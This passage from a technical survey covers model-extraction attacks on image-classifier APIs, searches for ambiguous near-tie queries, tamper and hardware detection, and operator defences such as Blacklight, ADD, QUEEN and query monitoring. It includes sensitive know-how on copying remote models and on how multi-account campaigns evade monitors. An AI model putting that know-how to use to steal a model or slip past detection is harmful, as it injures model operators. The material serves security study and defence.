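The paper also argues against ambiguous queries. When an attacker alters images until the remote model is uncertain, the model's answers are often wrong or ambiguous, which can make it harder for the surrogate to learn patterns that apply to real images. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, CloudLeak and a second method that alters images both reached about 88%, with 500,000 and 5 million queries respectively. Marich, Karmakar and Basu's method that favours uncertain queries, reached 90.7% with 100,000, and E³ scored higher than all three.

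However, part of E³'s lead comes from how it trains the surrogate. When E³ and an older method, Knockoff Nets, both had 50,000 images from the right distribution, E³'s surrogate was 3.9 points more accurate. E³ trains on small crops first and uses temperature scaling. Neither technique needs extra queries, so it makes sense to try improving a disappointing surrogate's training before paying for more queries.

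E³'s success also depends on having suitable images. ImageNet covers CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles well, so the result is weak evidence that E³ would work on medical scans or industrial sensor data. Stealix, a prompt-evolving method, addresses some of these cases with an image generator. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, satellite images, everyday photographs, and pictures in several styles, including drawings. They report accuracy up to 22.2% higher than other methods under a low query budget.

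Zhuang and colleagues found that the fitness of a prompt in Stealix correlates strongly with how close the prompt's images are to real ones in a feature space. Stealix therefore looks for typical examples of a class rather than ambiguous ones. It also relies on a generator that can already draw the subject, and the researchers note that it struggles with medical images when the generator has learned little about them.

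### Which comparisons are fair

It is tempting to rank these methods by their CIFAR-10 accuracy, but they solved different problems.

| Method | Queries | Returned by the model | Images needed | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | 820,000 | Scores | None | 74.6% |
| QEDG | 30,000 | Labels | None | 43.9% |
| E³ | 100,000 | Scores | ImageNet | 94.4% |

Oliynyk and colleagues identify several conditions that affect a copy's fidelity. Every paper in their review that compared scores with labels found that scores produce better copies, which puts QEDG at a disadvantage in the table. The original's accuracy also limits the copy's fidelity, which favours E³, whose original was 95% accurate compared with 82.5% for BAM's. A surrogate trained from scratch does better when the original was also trained from scratch rather than pretrained.

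The attacker's data can matter even more. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the attacker's images were more complex than the original training data, and generally worse when they were simpler. They also copied CIFAR-10 classifiers using only images from a diffusion model and at most 45,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 images in the original training set. According to the paper, this performed about as well as earlier data-free attacks that used a hundred times as many queries. Unlike BAM, though, their attack relies on a diffusion model trained on a vast number of pictures, so "data-free" describes it only loosely.

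Comparisons within a paper are therefore more useful than comparisons between papers for deciding whether to use ambiguous queries. BAM's low- and high-confidence runs used the same original model, surrogate design and number of queries, and QEDG's ablation changed only the parts under test. Together, these comparisons support using ambiguous queries if the set is varied, but neither shows that a genetic algorithm is the best way to find them.

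If relevant public images are available, querying a random sample of 50,000 to 100,000 of them is a better first step than a BAM-style search. A genetic search for ambiguous inputs makes more sense when there are no suitable images or generators, the service returns scores, and the budget allows several hundred thousand queries. A searcher with public images could also use the last part of the query budget on ambiguous variants evolved from them. To test whether this helps, the searcher can train a second surrogate on the same number of additional public images instead of the variants, then compare how often each surrogate agrees with the original model on images neither was trained on.

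## Using ambiguous queries to check and test models

Copying a classifier can take hundreds of thousands of queries, but five may be enough to show that it has changed if they are near-ties, inputs for which the model scores two labels almost equally. The checker records the model's labels for these inputs, sends them again later and looks for differences. Finding out why a label differs is harder, because running the same model on another kind of processor can also flip a near-tie.

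### Why near-ties change first

If a change to the model raises the runner-up's score relative to the top score by more than the margin between them, the label flips. Suppose a little retraining lowers the log-odds of class A against class B by 0.05 on every input. Scores of (0.97, 0.03) for A and B become (0.9685, 0.0315) and the label stays A, but scores of (0.505, 0.495) become (0.4925, 0.5075) and the label changes to B.

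If the retraining had raised the log-odds instead, neither label would have changed. A near-tie on one side of the boundary detects shifts in only one direction, so a checker needs near-ties on both sides. The halving search supplies both, because it ends with two almost identical inputs that have different labels.

Queries that tie more classes are more sensitive to alterations of the model. If k classes are exactly tied and an alteration shifts their scores at random, each is equally likely to end up with the highest score, so the label changes with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

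If the service returns scores, the checker can compare them even when no label flips. Near-ties still help, but less than they do when the service returns only labels. In a two-class model, a small shift in log-odds changes a score p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. A shift of 0.05 moves a tied score by about 0.0125, which is visible at two decimal places. The same shift moves a score of 0.97 by only about 0.0015, which is usually too small to see at that precision.

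### Detecting tampering

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compared four ways of making queries that reveal tampering from a model's output labels alone. They altered three small classifiers of handwritten digits by rounding the weights to 8 bits, setting small weights to zero, retraining on 300 images, or embedding a watermark (a hidden proof of ownership). They also tested another digit classifier with a trojan, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a secret pattern. None of these changes lowered accuracy by much more than one percentage point.

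| Queries | Needed to make them | Share that changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | Some real inputs | Below 2%, or about 5% for the trojan |
| Images of random black and white pixels | The input format | About 45% for the trojan |
| Test images that flip when every weight changes slightly | The weights | Up to about 50% |
| Test images pushed just across the boundary | Gradients | Up to 86% |

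These shares determine how many queries a check needs. If each query changes its label with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of s queries detects the alteration is

c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, so s = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For a 99% chance of detection, the checker needs 7 queries if p is 50%, 228 if it is 2% and 459 if it is 1%. The formula doesn't apply to near-copies, which tend to flip together, so variety matters here too.

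Images pushed across the decision boundary were best on average at detecting altered models, but images of random pixels came second and required no search or access to the model. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that this is because anyone who alters a model wants to keep its accuracy, which constrains the boundaries near real inputs but leaves them free to move elsewhere. Tests of a genetic search that starts from noise should therefore check whether its final images detect changes better than its first generation.

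*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) searches for the decision boundary without using the classifier's weights or gradients. It encodes a few real images as latent vectors and alters them with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes and moves in the direction of the better ones. The search minimises the gap between the logarithms of the original class's score and the highest other score, and stops when the label is about to change. Adding random noise around that point then produces queries on both sides of the boundary. The method requires an autoencoder trained on data similar to the classifier's training data.

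Wang and colleagues used five of these queries to test models that classify digits, small photographs and faces. The queries detected every compressed model and every model with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour like a trojan. Ordinary images detected only 10% to 20% of the backdoored models.

Their experiments also show that queries closer to the boundary detect alterations better. With the smallest noise, one query detected 65% of alterations, and five detected all of them. With noise 50 times larger, one query detected 30%, and detecting all of them took nine. At the default setting, detection rose from 59% with one query to 95% with two. The formula for independent queries predicts 83% for two queries, so it is only a rough guide.

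To detect tampering with a model, Bai and colleagues use gradients to place queries near ties among several classes, then check only the returned labels. They tested six kinds of tampering on three datasets. The hardest to detect included targeted attacks, which change a model's behaviour on individual inputs. On CIFAR-10, a single query near a two-way tie detected 35.7% of these attacks, and one near a ten-way tie detected 65.2%. Both figures are below the 50% and 90% expected for exact ties and random shifts, but detection still rises with the number of tied classes. With five queries near ties of enough classes, they detected every case.

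The proof that sensitivity grows with the number of tied classes is less convincing than these measurements. The proof uses the cross-entropy between the old and new scores as its measure of sensitivity, but when the model hasn't changed, this equals the entropy of the old scores rather than zero.

A genetic algorithm could replace the gradients in either gradient-based method by minimising the gap between the top scores. BAM's tendency to move towards junctions is a drawback when mapping boundaries for a copy, but it would be an advantage here. However, ties among ten classes are much harder to find without gradients, so a black-box search may have to use ties among two or three classes and send more queries. Working without gradients also takes longer. Bai and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds per query for their method on a small CIFAR-10 network and 0.69 seconds for PublicCheck.

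Whether a black-box search is worthwhile depends on who is checking the model. Bai and colleagues argue that it has little practical advantage, because the model's owner can make the queries with full access and pass them to a trusted third party. They add that a black-box search might record the answers of a model that someone has already altered. Wang and colleagues consider brokers who sell access to models they didn't develop, and models that come as sealed programs or have no gradients. A customer whose provider won't supply test queries is in a similar position, and can use a genetic search to tell whether the model has changed since its answers were first recorded, but not whether it was genuine then.

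### When ordinary images are enough

Ordinary images require no search, and sending more of them often costs very little. At a flip rate of 2%, a check needs 228 ordinary images for a 99% chance of detection, which would have cost about two cents at Amazon's 2016 price. Near-ties with a flip rate of 45% would reduce that to eight queries, saving 220 per check. If finding the near-ties took 20,000 queries, they would reduce the total number of queries only after 91 checks.

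Ordinary images are better for detecting large alterations and for occasional checks, because their margins are usually wide and harmless numerical differences will rarely change their predicted labels. However, a small search for near-ties on the owner's own copy puts no load on the remote service, which makes near-ties more attractive.

Near-ties are more useful for detecting smaller changes to a model. Le Merrer and Trédan set more and more of one network's small weights to zero. For the mildest changes they could detect, between 0.01% and 0.5% of ordinary images changed label, compared with 1% to 10% of images chosen for their sensitivity to the weights. For a 99% chance of detection, a tester would need about 46,000 ordinary images at a rate of 0.01%, but 459 selected images at a rate of 1%. Neither kind of image revealed still milder changes, including one that altered the model's accuracy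 by 0.02 percentage points.

### Identifying the hardware and software

Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, illustrate this by rounding to a whole number after each addition. Adding 100.4 and 0.4, then 0.5, gives 102, but adding 0.4 and 0.5, then 100.4, gives 101. Real calculations keep many more digits, but a neural network performs millions of operations, and different processors may order them differently.

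Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, ran three image classifiers on nine machines with the same version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The outputs fell into at least four groups, depending on the type of processor. The differences seem to arise when the software plans the calculation. In TensorFlow's mobile version, a plan prepared on one machine gave identical results on all three machines tested, but plans prepared on different machines could give different results when run on the same machine.

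The differences are tiny, so they change a label only if the top two scores are extremely close. For one digit image, the model returned "9" on an Intel processor, with a lead of 0.00000095 over the second-highest score, and "4" on an AMD processor, with a lead of 0.00000024. Schlögl and colleagues used gradients to make 100 images with nearly tied top scores for each dataset. The label differed between processors for 48% of the digits, 12% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

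Their follow-up, *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), searches for images whose label singles out one of four processor types. The search first uses gradients on a local computer to bring the top two scores within about a millionth of each other. It then uses gradients from the other processors to find an input that only one of them labels differently. From 400 test images per dataset, the search succeeded on 70.5% for Fashion-MNIST and 28.25% for CIFAR-10. It found none for ImageNet in a reasonable time.

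A genetic algorithm is poorly suited to margins this small. In a two-class linear model on 784 pixels, where mutations typically shift the log-odds by 0.36, only about one in 200,000 children of an exactly tied parent would have a margin below a millionth. A binary search between two inputs, each scored 0.97 for a different class, could reach that margin in about 22 steps, but only if the service accepts unrounded pixel values. Rounding pixels to whole numbers typically shifts the log-odds by 0.03, about 15,000 times more than that margin allows. Schlögl and colleagues note that boundary samples would have more uses if they survived 8-bit rounding.

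Zhang and colleagues extended this work to graphics processors (GPUs) and language models, using two methods. The first makes border images, which a model labels differently on different platforms. The second trains a classifier to recognise patterns in the digits of the returned scores, so it needs precise scores but not near-ties. In the table, F1 combines missed and false identifications into one score, where 1 is perfect.

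| Test | What it had to distinguish | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, score patterns of one language model | 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software routine | 83.9% accuracy | 5.6% |
| Black-box, border images | 7 number formats | F1 of 0.147 to 0.345 | 0.144 |
| Black-box, score patterns of image classifiers | 7 number formats | F1 of 0.486 to 0.677 | 0.144 |
| Black-box, score patterns of language models | 4 number formats | 22.7% to 60.3% accuracy | 25% |

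In the white-box tests, Zhang and colleagues had the same model as the provider. In the black-box tests, they had to prepare on other models and hope that the patterns carried over, which they often didn't. The gap is wider than the numbers suggest, because the black-box tests asked only which number format the model used, not which GPU ran it. (The best border-image result may also be too high. The scores for the seven formats average 0.31, not the 0.345 that the paper reports.)

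Near-ties found on the remote model itself would avoid the problem of transferring patterns from other models, but they could only show that something had changed. To identify the processor now running the model, a checker needs to know how the model answers on each candidate processor, which normally requires a copy of the model.

A finished set of queries for identifying platforms should include several that separate each pair of candidates. It should also give the right answer on machines that weren't used in the search, and at every batch size (the number of inputs processed together) that the service is likely to use. Zhang and colleagues found that some border images worked at only a few batch sizes. They could make border images for an RTX 8000 and an A100, but not for an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, which are similar GPUs. Because some platforms can't be told apart, the checker needs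 to allow the answer "either of these". It also needs to allow "none of these", because the service may run on hardware that wasn't among the candidates.

### Separating tampering from harmless changes

A provider who moves an unaltered model to a server with a different type of processor could set off a false alarm in a tampering test. The classifiers in *iNNformant* were deterministic on each type of processor, meaning that they always gave the same answer to the same input, but they gave different labels on different types. This result casts doubt on Le Merrer and Trédan's statement that false alarms cannot happen if the original model is deterministic. It also casts doubt on the tests by Wang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, which treat a single changed label as proof of tampering.

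Some software updates don't have this effect. Schlögl and colleagues found equivalent results for all the recent TensorFlow versions they tried. Zhang and colleagues tested one model on one GPU and found no measurable difference between versions of CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia GPUs. Batch size made a difference, and a service's batch size can vary with the number of other customers using it.

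The simplest protection is to avoid the closest ties. In the boundary samples of Schlögl and colleagues, scores differed between processors by around a millionth. Retraining in the earlier two-class example moved the gap between the tied scores by 0.025. A query with a margin of 0.001 would detect that retraining, but its margin would be about a thousand times too large for the numerical differences to flip its label. The checker needs scores with at least three or four decimal places to select such queries.

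With less precise number formats, the size of a shift in log-odds may not be enough to distinguish retraining from a change of server, whichever queries are used. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, numbers between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625. If the model computes its logits in this format, a harmless change in rounding could shift the log-odds by more than the 0.05 in the retraining example.

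Requiring more than one changed label also reduces false alarms. Suppose that tampering flips each query's label with probability 50% and a harmless move flips each with probability 1%, independently. With 20 queries, an alarm set to go off at the first flip would go off after 18% of harmless moves. An alarm set at three flips would go off after 0.1% of them and still detect 99.98% of tampering. If a harmless change flips many near-ties at once, the false alarm rate will be higher, so the checker has to measure it.

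An owner can filter out unstable queries by running the unaltered model on several processor types, library versions and batch sizes, and removing queries whose labels change. The remaining queries need a fresh test under different conditions, because the first test helped select them. If no label flips in 300 independent trials, the true flip rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. The owner should also compress, retrain and backdoor copies of the model, and confirm that the queries detect these changes more often than the same number of ordinary or random images.

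A customer with only remote access can't run these tests. Repeating each query at different times over a week would reveal some variation from batch size and shared servers, but might miss a rare hardware upgrade. Several changed labels are a reason to ask the provider what happened, not proof of tampering. After a legitimate update, the customer has to record new answers and may need new queries.

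### Searching for unusual defects

Testers can also use ambiguity to find inputs that a model handles unexpectedly. In *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) compared two measures of uncertainty. The first is the margin between the model's top two scores. The second is dropout disagreement, which is measured by running the same input 50 or 100 times with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. Disagreement is the share of runs that don't return the original label.

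They first measured how well a small margin separates adversarial examples from images that the model classifies correctly. They used a common measure, the probability that a random adversarial image has a smaller margin than a random correctly classified one. For four standard attacks, this probability was above 99% on digits and CIFAR-10, but for one attack it fell to 79% on ImageNet.

The attacks reduce the correct class's score step by step and stop soon after another class overtakes it, so they would end near the boundary even if most of a model's mistakes were not near-ties. Two testing tools that make random mutations found errors with average margins of 0.38 to 0.66, compared with less than 0.1 for most of the attacks.

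Correctly classified images usually had a large margin and low disagreement, while adversarial ones usually had a small margin and high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built a genetic algorithm called KuK to find the exceptions:

- inputs with a small margin and low disagreement;
- inputs with a large margin and high disagreement;
- correctly classified inputs that look adversarial by both measures;
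- adversarial examples that look safe by both measures.

KuK starts with noisy copies of one image, and no pixel value may differ from the original by more than 0.3. It keeps a population of 100 candidates and runs for up to 50 generations. It chooses parents by tournament selection, crossover swaps random pixels between them, and mutation adds white noise. The crossover rate is 0.5 and the mutation rate is 0.005.

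To find an input with a small margin and low disagreement, KuK changes its fitness function during the run. It first rewards smaller margins. Once any candidate's margin is below 0.3, each candidate's fitness becomes 1 if its own margin is below that limit and 0 otherwise, minus its disagreement. Selection then favours candidates that keep a small margin while their disagreement falls below 0.4. A single weighted sum might not work as well, because the two measures usually move in opposite directions and a large improvement in one could outweigh a failure in the other.

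The unusual inputs lowered the average success rate of existing defences by 35%. In the most extreme case, 97.5% of the unusual inputs got past a defence on a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 5.5% of the usual ones. A defence that looks for low confidence can evidently miss adversarial examples that don't have it, so testing such a defence only on near-ties would make it look better than it is.

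KuK needs a version of the model with dropout switched on, which a remote service won't normally provide. It also needs about 505,000 runs of the network for each starting image and each type of input, if it tests 5,000 candidates with 100 dropout runs each. A remote tester could use the returned scores to search for small margins, but would have to estimate disagreement from several surrogate models, which may not behave like the original.

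A model's owner could also use dropout disagreement to choose queries for detecting tampering. It measures how often a query's label changes when the network changes slightly, which is close to what a tamper check needs. A near-tie with low disagreement may therefore be a poor choice. Selecting queries with a small margin and high disagreement seems worth testing, though dropout and real tampering alter a network in different ways.

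More recent boundary testers, such as Merabishvili and colleagues, also check whether an input is realistic. A finished test set should contain inputs that several people label the same way without seeing the model's answer. If people disagree about an image, the model's uncertainty may be reasonable rather than a defect. The tester should also rerun each failure on another processor or numerical library. A wrong label that disappears there may still matter to users, but it depends on rounding, and retraining probably won't fix it.

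The generated set also has to reveal more distinct faults than ordinary test images do. It should be compared with the ordinary images that have the smallest margins, not a random sample, because a tester can find those low-margin images by sorting a pool the model has already scored. A genetic search is worth its extra queries only if it finds faults that this sorting misses.

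## What the model's operator can detect and withhold

The operator of a remote model sees every query and decides how much of each answer to return. The operator can fairly easily notice a genetic search that runs through one account, because its queries differ measurably from ordinary traffic, but telling the search from an honest audit is much harder. The operator can also alter answers, but the alterations that most damage a copy of the model trained on them also mislead some honest users.

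### What a search looks like from the server

A search that starts from noise stands out from its first query, because random images look nothing like customers' photographs. From the second generation on, its queries also resemble earlier ones, because each child is an altered version of one or two parents. An unusually high share of low-confidence answers may take longer to appear. If a population of 20,000 takes ten generations to reach the decision boundary, the model will have answered 200,000 queries by then.

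Low confidence is the simplest of these traces to measure. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes Boundary Detection, a method that flags an account if the top two scores are nearly equal for many of its queries. The operator has to choose how many such queries trigger a flag.

Suppose that 2% of normal queries get ambiguous answers. If each of an account's n queries has that chance, independently of the others, the probability that at least 30% of them are ambiguous is

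P = Σ C(n, j) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j from 0.3n to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j queries out of n.

| Queries from the account | Ambiguous answers that make 30% | Chance for an honest account | False alarms among a million honest accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,200 | 860 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 in 510,000 | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 1 in 200 million | 0.005 |

Thirty queries are therefore enough to make a 30% share implausible, even for a service with a million accounts, if it checks each account only once. Checking after every query would produce more false alarms.

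Both assumptions behind the table are doubtful in practice. Queries from one customer are often related. If a camera sends 30 nearly identical pictures of one object, the answers will probably be either all ambiguous or all clear, so the chance of reaching a 30% share is about 2%, not 1 in 200 million. Customers also differ. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to people who use the model only for difficult cases, and 30% of their queries are ambiguous. If ten other accounts are running genetic searches with the same share, the detector can't separate the two groups, and only about 1% of its alarms will come from searches. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing an account's queries but isn't enough to justify closing the account.

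In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a simple confidence threshold detects attempts to copy a classifier. They set the threshold to accept 95% of honest queries. To simulate a copier, they sent each classifier images from a different dataset. The threshold missed 5% of these images on a digit classifier, 34% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on Fashion-MNIST, because classifiers often give confident answers to unfamiliar images. It would probably detect more queries from a search that seeks low confidence, but they didn't test one.

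### Matching similar queries

Blacklight looks for families of similar queries and ignores which account sent them. Li, Shan and colleagues, in *Blacklight*, designed it to compare each new image with all stored ones in four steps:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the image and round its pixel values coarsely, so that slight differences between images mostly disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 or 50 values along the pixels and hash the contents at each position, which turns them into a number that can't easily be reversed.
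3. Keep 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of a stored fingerprint.

The researchers ran eight attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every one. It first detected seven of the attacks after an average of two to eight queries. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Checking a small image against a million fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier itself.

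The false alarm rate depends on how similar honest users' images are to each other. It was below 0.1% on the classifiers' own datasets, 0.37% for a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% for frames from videos of faces. According to the paper, Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million images a day, so a rate of 0.37% would mean wrongly rejecting 1.1 million of them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare individual queries because honest queries can be unexpectedly similar.

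These detection rates may not apply to a search for ambiguous queries. All eight attacks refine one image until the classifier mislabels it, which produces thousands of near-duplicate images. Li and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks that train a surrogate. An operator worried about copying should run a genetic search against their own model and measure how much of it Blacklight detects.

Lee and colleagues add a second check, based on timing. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose each query, so the scores are correlated over time. The researchers expect no such correlation in ordinary surveillance footage, although that seems optimistic for a slowly changing scene. A genetic search should produce a similar correlation, because the average top score falls from one generation to the next.

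The method collects similar queries before testing their scores for correlation. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest ones, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. But when attacks are rare, a 6% error rate still produces many false alarms. If one sequence in 1,000 came from an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for every attack detected.

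### Comparing traffic with a reference

The operator can also compare an account's recent queries, as a group, with the model's training data. ADD, a detector by Mei and colleagues, stores the features the model computes from each account's last 16 or 32 queries. It groups these by predicted class and measures how far each group's mean and spread are from those of the training images in the same class. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class.

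With a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, an improved version of ADD missed at most 5% of the copier's queries on each of the five classifiers tested. When the honest users' images came from a different source than the training data, it missed between 2% and 6%. These results are much better than the confidence threshold's, but the operator would still need to respond gently to flagged queries, because the detector wrongly flags one honest query in 20.

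Mei and colleagues acknowledge that detectors which examine accounts separately are weaker when an attacker uses many accounts. The comparison in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language* (2026) can therefore cover one account, a group of accounts or all traffic over a short period.

The most detailed test of group monitoring uses conversations with a language model, not images. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, added simulated copying campaigns of 50 accounts each to real chat traffic. No account sent more than a typical user. Detectors that examined accounts separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual queries caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

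The campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, far more than one would expect on a large service. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector combined an acceptable false-alarm rate with useful detection. Thresholds also became outdated. When Khilar set one on early weeks and never updated it, it gave false alarms in 12% of weeks instead of the intended 1%. Campaigns designed with the monitor in mind were harder to detect.

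### Returning less information

Rounding the returned scores can give confident candidates the same fitness, but this may only slow a search down. For the earlier logistic regression on 784 pixels, about 87% of random images would get a top score below 1 with five decimal places, 49% with two, and 28% with one. Even with one decimal place, selection could start from the 28% of images that score below 1.

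If the operator returns only the top class, the searcher doesn't have the scores to compute cross-entropy and has to rank candidates by distance or by a surrogate's scores. If the operator adds noise, some confident answers look like ties, so the searcher has to repeat queries.

Each of these measures makes the service less useful to honest users. If it gives scores to only one decimal place, a customer can't set a rule such as "accept the answer if its score is at least 0.97". If it returns only the top class, a doctor doesn't see a second diagnosis that scored almost the same. Noise makes thresholds unreliable. For example, suppose a customer sends every answer that scores below 0.80 to a human reviewer. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer with a true score of 0.85 would go to the reviewer 16% of the time.

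At least one large provider, Google Cloud, still returns scores. According to its documentation, the Vision service gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a "topicality" value for the label's relevance to the whole image. The service returns ten results by default, and it sorts object detection results by confidence. An image can correctly have several labels, such as "dog" and "grass", so equal label scores don't necessarily mean that the model is undecided. The operator of such a service would need a different definition of ambiguity to count ambiguous answers.

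### Returning altered answers

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence meant to make the model's answers harmful to a copy trained on them. The defence maps each query to a point in two dimensions, where the training images of each class form a cluster. Queries near a cluster's centre count as sensitive because images there are the most useful for training. The defence tracks how much of each central region the queries have covered. Once coverage passes a threshold, it alters the scores returned for further queries that overlap with earlier ones.

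QUEEN alters the scores to reverse the copy's training. It uses models that the operator has trained for this purpose to estimate what the copy would currently return, then doubles that estimate and subtracts the true scores. If the true scores are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the estimate is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the service returns (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Training on these altered scores lowers the copy's first score from 0.6 towards 0.5, instead of raising it towards the true score of 0.7.

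Chen and colleagues compared QUEEN with simpler measures on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 50,000 photographs from other sources as queries. The table's third column shows the accuracy of the best copy produced by any attack they tried, including attacks that try to reconstruct the original scores.

| What the service returns | Accuracy of a copy trained directly on the answers | Accuracy of the best copy | Accuracy of the service |
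|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 87.4% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 86.8% | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| Top class only | 83.8% | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Scores with added noise | 66.2% | 86.4% | 92.7% |
| QUEEN's altered scores | 10.0% | 84.2% | 90.0% |

Against direct copying, QUEEN made the copy no more accurate than guessing. Against the strongest attack, it did only one percentage point better than returning the top class alone, and it lowered the service's accuracy by 2.7 points. Rounding made almost no difference. A defence that always leaves the top class unchanged can't reveal less than a service that returns only the top class.

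Withholding scores may hinder a genetic search more than the table suggests, because the copiers in this experiment did not need the scores to choose their photographs. A genetic search uses the scores both to choose its queries and to train the surrogate. No one appears to have published a test of QUEEN or D-ADD against a search for ambiguous inputs.

D-ADD combines the ADD detector with a blunter response, which is to return a random answer to any query it flags. Copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from between 87% and 91% accuracy to between 10% and 12%, where guessing gives 10%. This worked even when the service returned only labels. The classifiers' own accuracy stayed the same on three datasets and fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the other two. (The paper's text puts the largest drop at under 0.1%, which its own table contradicts.)

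Those figures come from test images similar to the training data, so they may understate the harm to customers whose images differ. At the threshold used to compare detectors, which flags 5% of honest queries, a ten-class service would replace its answer with a different class for about 4.5% of honest queries. Customers couldn't tell which answers had been replaced, whereas they would know if a query had been rejected.

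### Honest users who look like attackers

Ambiguous queries are normal in many jobs, because people often turn to a classifier for the cases they can't settle themselves, such as a blurred digit or an early-stage tumour. QUEEN may serve these users badly from the start, because it alters the scores of every query outside the central regions, even when the account has done nothing suspicious. Chen and colleagues observed that misclassified images tend to lie far from the cluster centres, and many ambiguous ones probably do too.

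Auditors are even harder to distinguish from attackers. A customer who checks a model for tampering might send only five near-ties. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the chance of five ambiguous answers in a row is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million, so the check would look like an attack. If the operator waited for at least 30 queries before judging an account, it would not flag this customer, but it would still flag a tester who sends hundreds.

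Khilar found the same problem with language models. Small groups of simulated honest accounts that ran a standard mathematics test on the model triggered the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as copying did. A better detector can't always solve this. Suppose an honest group whose queries are statistically identical to an attacker's appears in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Khilar shows that no detector can catch the attacker in more than α/π of weeks. If auditors appear in 10% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1%, the limit is 10%.

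The operator therefore needs information other than the queries. Auditors could register in advance and receive full scores under an agreed query limit, which would also give the operator someone to contact about an alarm. For everyone else, Li and colleagues prefer rejecting suspicious queries to banning accounts, because a false alarm then denies an honest user one answer instead of the whole service.

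Some systems can't tolerate even that. A driver-assistance system that processes 30 frames a second would lose a frame about every two seconds at Blacklight's false-alarm rate for video. A moderation system that refuses to classify an image still has to publish or block it. Zhao and colleagues consider it particularly difficult to balance protection and performance in such high-stakes uses. Here the operator should keep answering truthfully and rely on access controls, query limits and human review of suspicious accounts.
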